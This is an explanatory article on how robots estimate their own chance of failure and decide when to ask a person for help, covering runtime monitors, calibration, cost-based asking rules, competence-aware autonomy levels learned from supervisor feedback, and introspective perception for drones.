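# How robots predict their own failures and decide when to ask for help

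## What it means for a robot to predict its own failures

Robots that work outside the laboratory make mistakes in situations their designers did not foresee. Some therefore carry extra software that estimates how likely the robot is to fail at its current task. When the estimated risk is high enough, the robot slows down, stops or hands the decision to a person. Engineers call the estimate self-assessment and the component that computes it during operation a monitor.

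*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are several bowls on the counter and one is metal. Picking the wrong bowl may start a fire, but a robot that asks about everything doesn't save anyone work. In the paper's system, a language model lists four possible next steps, adds a fifth option for "something not listed", and assigns each a probability. The software then discards options below a threshold set by conformal prediction, a method that uses past examples to keep errors under a chosen rate. If only one option is left, the robot acts on it; otherwise, it asks for help. In the experiments, robots using this system needed 10 to 24% less help than robots using the comparison methods.

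Whether the robot should ask for help depends on how likely it is to choose wrongly and how bad a ruined microwave would be compared with the inconvenience of a question. Most research on self-assessment focuses on estimating the likelihood of a wrong choice.

### Failure, competence and self-assessment

A forecast of failure must be about an event that someone can check. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a survey of 114 methods for judging robot behaviour, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) ask for a defined event, a time horizon and evidence that shows whether the event happened. "The robot will fail" includes none of these. "The plastic bowl will not be in the microwave within sixty seconds" defines the event and the time horizon, and a camera pointed at the microwave provides the evidence.

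Competence is a system's ability to do a task to a stated standard in a stated situation. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of an autonomous truck that delivers doughnuts while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it. A proper statement of the truck's competence would be roughly that, on this road network, it can avoid the gang over 80 km with 200 kg of doughnuts, at no more than 50 km/h, while the roadside sensors work between 0 and 30 °C. The statement doesn't hold outside those limits. The standard also depends on who is judging. A dispatcher may count on-time deliveries and a city official may count complaints, so the same truck can meet one standard and fail the other.

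Self-assessment is a robot's own estimate of how well it will do, or is doing, at a given task. Frasca, Thielstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Can You Do This?*, distinguish it from introspection, their term for working out what the robot is able to do at all. A robot may be able to lift objects and still be unlikely to lift a particular wet glass. The robot can make the estimate before, during or after the task. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (2023) points out that an early estimate can become outdated, because the surroundings, the task or other agents may change once the mission has begun. It proposes that the robot keep comparing what it expected to observe with what it does observe, and recompute the estimate when the two diverge.

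Detecting a failure already under way is easier than predicting one, but less useful. Suppose a robot arm is holding a cup and everything in the camera image looks normal, but its policy (the rule or network that turns observations into actions) has just proposed a movement that will knock the cup against a shelf. A monitor that looks only at the current image can't detect the problem. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a monitor with two parts. A detector scores the current image for signs of failure, and a predictor estimates how the scene will change under the proposed movement and scores that too. In simulated tasks with a policy called OpenVLA, the detector alone raised its first alarm on average 45% of the way through a failed attempt, with a missed failure counted as 100%. With the predictor added, the average fell to 33%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares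 of failures and successes judged correctly, rose only from 0.744 to 0.770, so the main benefit was earlier warning.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the wider field, defines lead time as the interval between an alarm and a specified failure event. Lead time is hard to measure because an operator may step in after the alarm. If nothing then goes wrong, the log shows an alarm followed by a success, even though the alarm may have been right. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), 29 to 38% of one monitor's alarms on two sets of tasks came before the failure's onset, as recorded by the simulator. Some of these alarms may have predicted the failure, while others may have been set off by something unusual in a run that happened to fail later, and timing alone is not enough to distinguish them.

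### What a monitor reads

The most useful way to classify monitors is by the data they use while the robot runs. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) groups monitors outside the monitored network by whether they use its input, its internal representation or its output. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) also covers monitors that use records of earlier outcomes.

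- **Sensor input.** The monitor looks at the camera image itself and judges whether it is the kind that causes trouble, for instance because of glare or motion blur.
- **Outputs.** The monitor checks whether the results hang together. If an object detector finds a car in the left camera's image and not in the right one's, or loses it for a single frame, something is probably wrong. The probabilities a network attaches to its answers belong here too.
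- **Internal activations.** These are the numbers that pass between the layers of a neural network. A monitor can store the patterns that occurred in training and compare new ones with them.
- **History of outcomes.** Rahman and colleagues describe a mobile robot that predicts how well its pedestrian detector will work at a place from earlier visits there, and drives itself only where the prediction is good. The robot in *Robotic Self-Assessment of Competence* (2020) compares its present environment with ones that a person has already labelled as within or beyond its competence. If none is similar, it asks the person.

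The classes overlap because nearly every learned monitor is trained on past successes and failures. They are based on the information a monitor uses when it makes a prediction.

Only some failure prediction is introspection in the strict sense of inspecting one's own inner states. Monitors that read a network's activations qualify, and those that read its probabilities arguably do too. *Introspective Perception* (Daftry, Zeng and colleagues, 2016) uses the term more broadly, for a drone's monitor that reads only the incoming video and by design ignores the workings of the vision algorithm it evaluates. An outside observer with the same video and record of past errors could make the same prediction. "Introspective perception" has nonetheless become a common name for any learned model that predicts when a robot's own perception will be wrong.

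Liang and colleagues explain that a policy's internal features can signal a failure before any sign of it appears in the scene, but engineers must refit a monitor that uses these features for every new policy. A monitor that relies on external observations can be moved from one policy to another.

A monitor's source of information also limits what it can find out. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) simulated thousands of failed pick-and-place attempts, each with a cause they had set in advance. When an object slipped from the gripper, a classifier that read the force sensors identified the cause (weak grip, heavy object or slippery surface) 98.6% of the time. The best classifier that read camera images managed about 55%, compared with 35% for always guessing the most common cause. They acknowledge that part of this gap comes from their design, because the simulator's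 images don't show grip force or friction. The classifiers also diagnosed failures after they happened, but a monitor that predicts failures from camera images alone has the same lack of evidence.

### Scores, probabilities and false alarms

A monitor usually produces a score and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. The false alarm rate is the share of successful runs that the monitor flags. Lowering the threshold catches more failures but also raises the false alarm rate.

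Researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to compare monitors without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher score than a randomly chosen successful run. Guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect monitor yields 1.

The AUROC depends only on how a monitor ranks runs by risk. A monitor that scores every failing run 0.60 and every successful run 0.55 has an AUROC of 1, but its scores are badly wrong as probabilities, since runs scored 0.55 never fail. The AUROC does not measure calibration, which is how closely the predicted probabilities match the actual failure rates. When a calibrated monitor gives runs a 30% chance of failure, about 30% of them fail. Calibration is not enough on its own either. If 2% of a robot's runs fail, a monitor that always reports 2% is perfectly calibrated but does not separate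 the runs that fail from those that succeed.

Engineers can often repair calibration afterwards. Pathak and Krishna rescaled one image classifier's confidence on held-out cases, which brought its average confidence to 0.574, close to its measured accuracy of 0.545. But rescaling works only if the original scores carry some information about which answers are right. Pathak and Krishna also tested six open vision-language models (networks that answer questions about images). One reported a confidence of 50 out of 100 on every grasp failure, and another reported 100, even when it answered that the cause could not be determined.

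When failures are rare, most of even a good monitor's alarms can be false. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 runs and 2% of them fail. A monitor that catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 5% of the successes will raise 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones, so about 73% of its alarms will be false.

| | Run fails | Run succeeds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| No alarm | 2 | 931 | 933 |
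| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Of the 67 alarms, 18 are correct and 49 are false, so an operator who responds to one finds a real problem about a quarter of the time. Successful runs outnumber failures 49 to 1, so false alarms on even a small share of them outnumber the correct alarms.

This effect tends to be hard to see in research benchmarks because the robots in them fail so often. The OpenVLA policy that Liu and colleagues monitored succeeded in 53.6% of its attempts. At that success rate, the same imaginary monitor would give about 418 correct alarms and 27 false ones per 1,000 runs, so 94% of its alarms would be right.

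### When to ask

Whether 49 false alarms are too many depends on costs. Let p be the chance that the robot fails if it carries on, F the cost of a failure and h the cost of asking for help. Assume for now that help always works. Carrying on has an expected cost of p × F, and asking costs h. The robot should therefore ask when p × F is greater than h, which is to say when

p > h / F.

If a failure is 50 times as bad as a question, the robot should ask when the chance of failure is above 2%. In the table, a run that has set off the alarm has a 27% chance of failing, and a run that has not has a chance of about 0.2%, so the robot should ask at every alarm, even though some will be false. Over 1,000 runs, it would ask 67 questions and miss two failures, which together are as bad as 167 questions. Without a monitor, the robot could ask every time or never ask, and either would be as bad as 1,000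 questions.

The reasoning comes from pattern recognition, where letting a classifier abstain is now called the reject option. C. K. Chow set out the best rule for abstaining in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) restates the rule with a penalty of 1 for an error and c for abstaining. The classifier should answer only if the probability of its most likely answer exceeds 1 − c. With c at 0.2, it should answer whenever it is more than 80% sure, so the decision is the same at 88% as at 96%.

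Chow's rule assumes true probabilities, but a learned monitor has only estimates. For such cases, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) recommends choosing the threshold from the costs and the measured rates of detection and false alarm. Often the monitor only needs to rank situations accurately by their risk of failure, so a badly calibrated one can still trigger questions at the right moments if someone has tuned its threshold on recorded outcomes. Calibration becomes essential when a person reads the monitor's output as a probability, or when the costs change and the threshold has to be adjusted.

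Asking is less worthwhile when the help is unreliable. Pathak and Krishna assigned a penalty of 3 to a question and 1 to a repair, plus a further 10 if the repair is wrong. Their simulated human gave the right cause 80% of the time, an unhelpful reply 15% of the time and a wrong cause 5% of the time. A robot whose diagnosis is right 40% of the time then has an expected penalty of 7.0 if it acts and 5.4 if it asks, so it should ask. At 80% accuracy the figures are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act. The robot should ask once its chance of being wrong passes about 41%. With a perfect helper, the threshold under the simple rule would be 30%. If the penalty for a question were 10, the robot should never ask.

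The vision-language models did not behave this way. As the stated penalty for asking a question rose from 1 to 10, three kept asking in every episode, and another asked in only 19 to 29% of episodes, even when the penalty was low. Pathak and Krishna conclude that designers should base the decision to ask on measured accuracy and stated penalties, not on the model's reported confidence.

### Choices that follow one another

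The cost rule treats each decision as if it stood alone. A robot on a long task faces a string of them, and a question now may spare it three later. The standard mathematical description of such problems is the Markov decision process, which has four parts:

- states, the situations the robot can be in;
- actions, the things it can do in each state;
- transition probabilities, the chance that an action in one state leads to each possible next state;
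- costs (or rewards, which are costs with the sign reversed).

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Solving the process means finding a good policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state. In the doughnut example of Israelsen and colleagues, each state gives the positions of the truck and the gang, and the actions are to go straight, turn left or right, go back or stay put. Each step on the road has a reward of −100, meeting the gang −1,000, and a safe arrival +1,000. A program called a solver looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually giving later rewards less weight. If the truck cannot see the gang and must infer the gang's position from sensors, the problem is a partially observable Markov decision process.

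A robot can treat asking for help as one of its possible actions. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) describes a tunnel-exploring robot that, at each step, either continues alone or alerts a remote operator, who can place a waypoint to guide it. A conventional rule would send an alert whenever the robot had moved less than 4 cm in more than 12 seconds. The paper's network instead learns from logged missions when an alert is likely to help. During training, it also predicts how much progress the robot would make alone and how much it would make after an operator intervened. The second prediction matters because operators differ, and even experts sometimes intervene without helping. In simulation and in a study with a physical robot, the robot explored more efficiently and sent fewer unnecessary alerts with the learned policy than with the fixed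 rule.

### When the world differs from the training data

Every probability in these calculations comes from past data or a designer's assumptions. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions those probabilities were based on and the conditions the robot now meets. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes three kinds. In covariate shift, the inputs look different but mean the same thing, as when a drone that learned from daytime images flies at night. In label shift, the mix of cases changes, as when a pedestrian detector moves to a country with more pedestrians. In concept shift, the relation between input and outcome changes, as when a drone's motors wear out and a command no longer produces the same movement.

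Ferreira and colleagues add semantic shift and novelty. In semantic shift, a familiar kind of object appears in an unfamiliar form, such as an overturned truck. In novelty, the object belongs to none of the network's categories, such as a dog on the road when the network has no category for dogs. They also caution against treating unfamiliarity as danger, because a network can handle some strange inputs well and fail on ordinary ones. They would therefore judge a monitor by whether it catches wrong predictions.

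A shift in conditions can damage one property of a monitor and spare another. Suppose the robot with 1,000 runs moves to a harder site where 20% of its runs fail, but failing and successful runs each look the same as before. The monitor still catches 90% of failures and flags 5% of successes, so its AUROC stays the same. But 82% of its alarms are now correct, up from 27%, and the failure probabilities engineers fitted at the old site are far too low. Worn motors can do more harm by making the monitor rank runs less accurately, because runs that look like past successes may now end in failure.

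## A delivery robot that learns how much supervision it needs

Designers can't test a robot in every place it will work, so a robot delivering packages on a university campus may start without reliable information about which doors and crosswalks it can manage alone. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the robot learn this from its supervisor's reactions. The paper's planner, called a competence-aware system, chooses each action together with a level of autonomy, meaning how much human involvement the action requires. The robot might go through one door alone, but ask first at the next or leave the job to a person.

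Several of the researchers also work on metareasoning, in which a planner judges the quality of its own planning, but a robot with a competence-aware system learns most of what it knows about its limits from a person. The longer journal version, *Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022), gives the full theory and reports tests of it in driving simulations.

### Three models in one planner

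The domain model describes the robot's surroundings as a Markov decision process with a goal, and the planner searches for the way to reach that goal with the lowest expected cost. In one state, for example, the robot might be at the east door of the library with the door closed.

The autonomy model lists the levels of autonomy and which of them the robot may use for each action in each state. Some of these limits are permanent, such as a law against autonomous driving in school zones, but the robot can get others lifted later. The model also assigns a penalty to operating at each level.

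The feedback model contains the signals the person can give, the estimated probability of each signal in each situation, a penalty for the person's effort, and a prediction of what happens when the person takes over.

The standard example has four levels and four signals: approval, disapproval, override and no feedback.

| Level of autonomy | How the action happens | Possible signals |
|---|---|---|
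| No autonomy | A person does it | No feedback |
| Verified | The robot asks first and acts only if the person agrees | Approval, disapproval |
| Supervised | The robot acts while a person watches, ready to take over | Override, no feedback |
| Unsupervised | The robot acts, and nobody has to watch | No feedback, or an override if someone happens to be there |

"No feedback" is informative at the supervised level, because a supervisor who watches an action and doesn't step in has in effect accepted it.

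Experience changes the robot's permissions and its estimates of what the person will do, but not the domain model. Basich and colleagues assume that this model is accurate enough wherever the person lets the robot act by itself. That assumption matters a good deal when the person is wrong to allow this.

### What happens at each level

In a competence-aware system, the transition probabilities (together, the transition function) also depend on the level of autonomy, because a person may block the action or take it over. Let T be the chance that the robot's own attempt leads to a particular next state, and H the chance that a person's attempt does. In the 2020 version, the chance of reaching that state is:

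- with no autonomy, H;
- with verified autonomy, the chance of approval × T, plus the chance of disapproval if the "next" state is the one the robot is already in;
- with supervised autonomy, the chance of no override × T, plus the chance of an override × H;
- with unsupervised autonomy, T.

Suppose a robot opens a certain door on 90% of its own attempts, while a person always succeeds. If the person approves 60% of the robot's requests to try, a request leads to an open door 54% of the time (0.6 × 0.9). Otherwise, either the person refuses or the robot tries and fails. If the person instead supervises the robot's attempts and overrides 20% of them, the door ends up open 92% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1).

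In the journal version, an approved action now runs under supervision, so the person who approved it can still take over. A person who happens to be present can now also override an unsupervised action. In both versions, the chance of each signal may depend on the level the robot used just before, since someone already watching may react differently from someone who has only just looked up.

Because the transition function includes the supervisor's reactions, the planner can compare a likely refusal with a detour. It treats a door that the supervisor will probably not let the robot open much like a door that is probably locked.

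### One door, with numbers

Say that it costs 10 for a person to open the door and 2 to ask permission. To keep the sums simple, assume that the robot's own attempt is free and always works, and that after a refusal the person opens the door. If p is the estimated chance of approval, the expected cost of asking is

2 + (1 − p) × 10.

This is less than 10 when p is greater than 0.2, so asking can be worthwhile even when the robot estimates a 75% chance of refusal.

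The robot must estimate p from the answers it gets. Published systems train classifiers for this, but a simple count shows the effect. The robot starts with one imaginary approval and one imaginary refusal, then adds each real answer to the count.

| Answers so far | Estimated chance of approval | Expected cost of asking | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 7.0 | Ask |
| 1 refusal | 0.33 | 8.7 | Ask |
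| 2 refusals | 0.25 | 9.5 | Ask |
| 3 refusals | 0.20 | 10.0 | Equal |
| 4 refusals | 0.17 | 10.3 | Leave it to the person |
| 8 approvals | 0.90 | 3.0 | Ask |

After four refusals the robot stops asking, so it stops learning about this door. If someone oils the hinges the next day, the robot won't find out. A run of approvals brings the cost of asking close to 2 but never below it, because every question has a cost of 2. To reduce the cost further, the robot needs a higher level of autonomy that lets it act without asking permission.

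The driving simulations in the journal version also use costs of 10 and 2, and add 1 for supervision, 3 for each refusal and 10 for each override. With the added cost of refusals, asking at the door would be worthwhile only if the chance of approval were above about 0.38. If the person were as likely to override as to refuse, supervision would always cost less than asking, because its initial cost and its cost when the person objects are both lower. Unsupervised autonomy would cost even less once the person allowed it. Basich and colleagues confirm that in their simulations, a robot that already knew the person's rules would never choose verified or supervised autonomy. Those two levels were useful only while the robot was still learning.

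### Permission for each new level

A robot that tried higher levels of autonomy without permission could do damage before it learned anything. Basich and colleagues therefore use a method called gated exploration. The robot considers only the levels it may already use and those next to them, and picks one at random, favoring levels that seem to require less time and human effort. If it doesn't yet have permission for that level, it asks a person. If the person agrees, the level is added to those permitted for that action in that situation. Otherwise, the permitted levels stay the same.

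In their example, a self-driving car is at first allowed to overtake a parked truck only with a person involved. It learns that its driver rarely overrides the manoeuvre in daylight, with a clear view and little traffic. It then asks whether it may overtake unsupervised in those conditions.

If the robot starts with only levels the person would allow, gated exploration ensures that it never uses one the person would forbid. The researchers call this property level-safety. It covers only permission, so a robot is still level-safe when it does something dangerous that its supervisor allows.

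For a given action in a given state, Basich and colleagues define the right level, which they call the system's competence, as the one with the lowest expected total cost if the robot knew exactly how the person tends to respond. The system is level-optimal in a state when it acts at that level, and its level-optimality is the share of states in which it does so. They report this share for most of their experiments.

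They prove that a system with gated exploration eventually becomes level-optimal everywhere. The argument rests on the law of large numbers. If each answer about a door is an independent draw from the same distribution, the observed share of approvals approaches the true one. At some point, one more answer has almost no chance of changing which level looks best. The system then stops exploring and uses the cheapest level it has permission for. The proof relies on these conditions:

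- the person's way of responding doesn't change over time;
- the person is reasonably consistent, giving the correct signal for a situation with at least some fixed probability;
- the robot doesn't neglect any combination of state and action, so feedback about each one keeps coming in;
- the robot can get from its first permissions to the best level in steps that the person would allow.

The robot in the table broke the third condition after four refusals. A robot can avoid this by occasionally asking even when it doesn't seem worthwhile, but people then have to put up with the extra questions. The theorem also gives no limit on how many answers "eventually" takes.

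### How many signals it took in simulation

For the journal version, Basich and colleagues simulated a car on a road map of Amherst, Massachusetts, with a new start and destination for each trip. Pedestrians, blocked views, other vehicles and obstructions could make a manoeuvre harder. The car was at first allowed to drive unsupervised on clear stretches of road, but not at intersections or around obstructions. Its simulated supervisor followed fixed rules. For example, it took over whenever the car tried to pass an obstruction on a single-lane road.

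Three versions of the supervisor followed these rules 80%, 90% or 100% of the time and otherwise responded at random. With all three, the car learned to use the best level in every state it could reach. The 80% supervisor had to give roughly twice as many signals as the more consistent ones. On one fixed route, the car's expected and average costs fell markedly within 40 signals.

The car also changed its routes. By the hundredth trip it tended to avoid downtown Amherst and the university, where pedestrians, blocked views and single-lane roads would have required a lot of human help. It could do this because the planner chooses the level of autonomy along with the route. A monitor that only raises an alarm at a bad intersection can't reroute the car before it gets there.

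The comparison was easy to win, though. The baseline car always drove under supervision and learned nothing, so its supervisor's workload grew steadily with every trip. A car with a few handwritten rules, such as "hand over at crowded intersections with a blocked view", would have been harder to beat.

In a second simulation, the obstacle task, a parked truck blocks the lane and the car has to use the oncoming lane to pass it. Basich and colleagues left out verified autonomy because there is no time to ask permission for every small movement in front of oncoming traffic. The car needed slightly more than 100 signals to reach the best level in every state it could enter. It didn't reach 100% over all the states in the model because it never visited some of them and so got no feedback there.

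No people took part in these simulations. The software also controlled the gate, granting unsupervised autonomy once the estimated chance of an override fell below 15% in the navigation task or 5% in the obstacle task. The results show that the learning works when the supervisor largely behaves as the theorem assumes, but they can't show whether real supervisors behave that way or give permission sensibly.

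### Two safety drivers

There is much less evidence from a real vehicle. Basich and colleagues put a competence-aware model on a prototype self-driving car, which could either drive under supervision or hand full control to its driver. They then looked at when two safety drivers had overridden the car by braking or accelerating, and calculated for each driver how three types of override correlated with 11 features of the situation that the model used.

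One feature's correlation with the second type of override was −0.15 for one of the two drivers and +0.26 for the other. The researchers conclude that no single feedback model fits everyone. That seems fair, although two drivers are too few to show how widely people vary.

They also say that no feature had a correlation stronger than 0.4 in either direction, and take this as a sign that the model lacked some of the features the drivers were reacting to. Their table, however, contains correlations of −0.549 and −0.410. Most of the others are weak, but missing features are only one possible reason. If a driver brakes only when there is both a pedestrian and a blocked view, braking will correlate weakly with each feature separately, even if the model includes both. The analysis also looked at what the drivers did, so it doesn't test whether the car learned to need less supervision.

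### Finding what the model leaves out

A supervisor's answers can look random if the robot doesn't record what the supervisor is reacting to. For example, a robot might be able to push doors open but not pull them, so its supervisor approves every push door and refuses every pull door. If the planner records only whether a door is open or closed, its records will show only that closed doors get approval about half the time.

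With the earlier penalties of 10 and 2, and equal numbers of the two kinds of door, this robot would ask every time, for an average penalty of 7. A robot that could tell the doors apart would ask only at push doors and leave pull doors to a person, for an average of 6. If it were also allowed to open push doors unsupervised, the average would be 5. It could also plan routes that avoid pull doors.

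Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy*, use the apparent randomness as a clue. If the supervisor is mostly consistent, feedback that the robot can't predict suggests that a feature is missing. Their method has four steps:

1. Find a state and an action for which the robot can't confidently predict any one signal, even though it has seen the combination at least 30 times.
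2. Among the features that the sensors supply but the planner ignores, look for the ones most strongly correlated with the feedback in that state.
3. Train a new predictor that includes the best candidate on 75% of the recorded feedback, and test it on the remaining 25%.
4. If the predictions improve by enough, add the feature to the planner's description of the world.

The planner can't start with every feature, because each one multiplies the number of states it must cover. The method adds no work for the supervisor, since it reuses answers the robot already has.

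Basich and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that delivered packages around a campus with some misleading cues. In one building, for example, the colour of each door matched its size exactly, although the supervisor cared only about size. When each delivery had a random start and destination, the robot added only features that the supervisor used, and it reached the best level in nearly all states. When it repeated a single delivery, it crossed only one street and never learned what mattered at crosswalks. Even then, it did much better than a robot that couldn't add features. That robot stayed below 40% of visited states at the best level, more than 40 percentage points behind, and needed over 100 more signals.

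*Improving Competence via Iterative State Space Refinement* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2021) reports a second version with 200 simulated deliveries. The robot found all four missing features: the size of a door, whether it could be pushed open, the visibility at a crosswalk, and the time of day. Level-optimality over all states rose from about 93% to roughly 100%. It started high because most places on the campus have no obstacle and the robot could already act alone there. The states the robot actually visited are a better test, and level-optimality over those finished above 90%.

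The robot used time of day as a stand-in for the number of pedestrians, which the supervisor was reacting to but the robot couldn't measure. This works as long as the two are correlated, so a robot that had learned the busy hours during term might be too cautious in the holidays. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* acknowledges that such substitutes can cause trouble in places where the correlation fails.

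The 2021 work also tested the method on a physical robot, a small wheeled TurtleBot3, in a layout with push and pull doors. The robot first took the shortest route and needed a person to open a pull door. After the planner added door type as a feature, the robot avoided that door and went through a push door, but then tried another pull door and got a refusal. It didn't yet have enough evidence to tell whether the problem was pull doors in general or the first door in particular. Its third route was longer but used only push doors. The test shows that the method can run on a real robot, but it covered a single journey through one small layout.

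The journal version applied the method to driving, with simulated passengers who cared about things the planner left out. One took over in bad weather, one worried about holding up the car behind, and one was in a hurry. In the obstacle task, the car reached the best level in all or nearly all the states it visited after fewer than 50 signals from each passenger. Without the method, it handed over to the passenger in many situations where it could have driven itself, because it couldn't distinguish them from those where the passenger would object.

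### Whose competence is it?

In the navigation task, the passenger who dislikes bad weather always takes over on snowy nights, although snow and darkness don't affect how the simulated car drives. By Basich and colleagues' definition, the car's competence on a snowy night is therefore "no autonomy" with this passenger, but may be "unsupervised" with another. Competence in this sense describes the person and the machine together, and depends on what the person will accept.

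A supervisor who underrates the robot therefore caps its competence. Overrating the robot is more dangerous because it can inflate that competence. Suppose a supervisor keeps approving attempts to open a door that is too heavy for the robot, and the domain model wrongly predicts that the attempts will work. The feedback model learns that approval is likely, so higher levels of autonomy look attractive. The system doesn't revise its domain model, so the level of autonomy comes down only if the supervisor notices the failures and starts to refuse.

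Basich and colleagues accept that, under their definition, the system is only as competent as its supervisor believes it to be. They argue that a definition based on performance alone would need an arbitrary cut-off for "good enough". People may also know about dangers that the robot can't detect, such as black ice on a pavement, and a robot that follows their feedback can account for those dangers without understanding them. The researchers expect supervisors to misjudge the robot less as they watch it work, and suggest a training period and standard criteria for giving feedback.

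One simulation partly supports this reply. A simulated supervisor followed the correct rules only 60% of the time at first and improved by 10 percentage points with each trip. The car learned the best levels about as quickly as it did with supervisors who were 90% or 100% consistent from the start. But this supervisor's mistakes were random and stopped after four trips. A supervisor with a fixed false belief, for example that the robot can't handle any heavy door, is perfectly consistent and can satisfy every condition of the theorem. The robot will then settle on "no autonomy" for heavy doors, and its level-optimality will be 100%.

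Recording how often the robot succeeds separately from how often people approve would reveal some of these errors. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* takes a step in this direction by listing the robot's competence and the supervisor's trust as separate factors that can set the level of autonomy. An operator could then see whether a robot is supervised because it fails or because someone doubts it. Success records would still be incomplete, since a robot that never gets to try a heavy door has no successes with one on record. A related planner chooses paths using predicted perception errors instead of a supervisor's opinion.

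Later work relaxes some of the original assumptions. *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy* (2023), Basich's doctoral dissertation, extends the theory to robots that can't be sure what state they are in. It also covers robots with several supervisors who differ from one another and whose own condition changes, which is the subject of *Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness* (Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein, 2023). The convergence guarantees still hold with such supervisors. *Learning Constraints on Autonomous Behavior from Proactive Feedback* (Basich, Mahmud and Zilberstein, 2023) deals with feedback that people give early, in reaction to what they expect the robot to do next. The original system would have attributed that feedback to whatever the robot was doing at the time.

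The assumption that a person's responses stay the same is harder to defend, because people adjust to the robot they supervise. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) examines how people's corrections depend on the robot's skill and on how easy its movements are to read. People also get tired, which the original model accounts for only roughly, by letting the cost of help depend on the level of autonomy the robot used last.

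Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib (2026), in *A Conceptual Framework for Shared Autonomy*, include the operator's engagement in the robot's planning problem as something the robot's choices can change. If the operator's attention is fading, the robot may wait, ask for confirmation or carry on alone, depending on how each option would affect the task and the operator's later readiness to help. They prove that the problem is still an ordinary Markov decision process, so standard solvers can handle it. A robot that plans this way might ask a question that isn't worth asking for its immediate benefit alone, if asking keeps the operator alert for a harder decision later.

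## Drones and ground robots that predict when their vision will fail

The delivery robot learns its limits from people's reactions, so it learns nothing from mistakes that people don't notice. Many errors in a robot's vision go unnoticed. If a drone misjudges the distance to a branch, its pilot may see nothing wrong until a crash is a second away. Introspective perception is meant to predict such errors before they cause harm.

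### A drone in the forest

Daftry and colleagues trained a monitor to do this for a small drone that flew between trees in Pittsburgh. The drone had one forward-facing camera. A computer on the ground estimated depth by comparing successive frames, built a local 3D map from the result, and chose among 78 possible flight paths, each 5 m long. This method works badly when the image is overexposed, and also when the drone turns on the spot, because the camera then never sees the trees from a second position.

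To train the monitor, the researchers needed to know how misleading the map was for each image. Labeling hours of video by hand would have taken too long, so they mounted a stereo camera beside the single one. A stereo camera has two lenses a fixed distance apart, so it can measure depth without moving. On data-collection flights, one program rated the flight paths using the single camera's map, and another rated them using the stereo depth, which the researchers treated as correct. Each image's label was the share of paths that the single-camera program correctly rated as clear or blocked. If it got 70 of the 78 right, the label would be about 0.90. An error in the depth of a distant tree that blocks no path doesn't affect the label, so the monitor learns about the errors that matter for flying.

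The data set had 60,000 images from summer and winter. Daftry and colleagues trained on 50,000 and kept the other 10,000 for testing, in unbroken stretches of video. If they had picked test frames at random, most would have had a nearly identical frame in the training set.

The monitor used two convolutional networks, a type of neural network suited to images. One processed the current frame and the other processed optical flow, the apparent motion of each part of the image over several frames. A support vector machine, a simpler learning method, turned their combined output into a score from 0 to 1, with higher scores for less reliable images. When the score exceeded 0.5, the drone dropped its plan and moved up, down or sideways without turning, for three seconds, until the score fell. These movements kept the drone from flying into whatever it had misjudged and gave the camera the kind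 of motion that makes depth easiest to estimate. The researchers designed the manoeuvres by hand for a few known problems.

In tests on recorded images, the researchers discarded the images that the monitor rated least reliable. The depth error in the rest was clearly lower than when they discarded images at random. In flight at 1.5 m/s, the drone with the monitor covered about 1,000 m on average before its pilot had to step in to prevent a crash. The drone flew farther with the monitor than without it, and the gain was largest in dense forest, with roughly one tree per 6 × 6 m.

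The flight result is harder to interpret than the result from recorded data. The drone had no stereo reference in these flights, so the researchers couldn't count the false alarms. They looked at some of the flagged images and found overexposure, fast turns and open ground unlike the forest in the training data, all plausible reasons for an alarm. But they didn't test a drone that made the same manoeuvres at random moments, so some of the gain may have come from interrupting the flight so often.

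### Can a vision system's own doubts be trusted?

An older approach needs no second model, because many vision algorithms already attach a probability to each answer, and a robot could act on that. In *Introspective Classification for Robot Perception*, Grimmett, Triebel and colleagues call a classifier introspective if these probabilities are realistic, so that it gives high probabilities to its correct answers and makes mistakes only when the probability is low.

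They trained seven kinds of classifier to tell stop signs from "lorries prohibited" signs. All seven separated the two perfectly. The researchers then showed them five other kinds of sign, for which both available answers were wrong, and measured each classifier's uncertainty by its normalised entropy:

H = −Σ p log p,

where p is the probability of each class and the base of the logarithm is the number of classes. With two classes, H is 1 when the classifier gives each a 50% chance, 0.47 at 90% to 10%, and 0 when it is certain.

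A method called LogitBoost had an average entropy between 0.01 and 0.06 on the unknown signs, where 0.02 corresponds to being 99.8% sure. A Gaussian process classifier averaged between 0.55 and 0.93, depending on the sign. Grimmett and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of boundaries each method uses to separate the classes. LogitBoost uses one, and an unfamiliar sign can lie far to one side of it. The Gaussian process averages over all the boundaries that would fit the training data. Far from that data, the boundaries give conflicting classifications, which pulls the average towards 50%.

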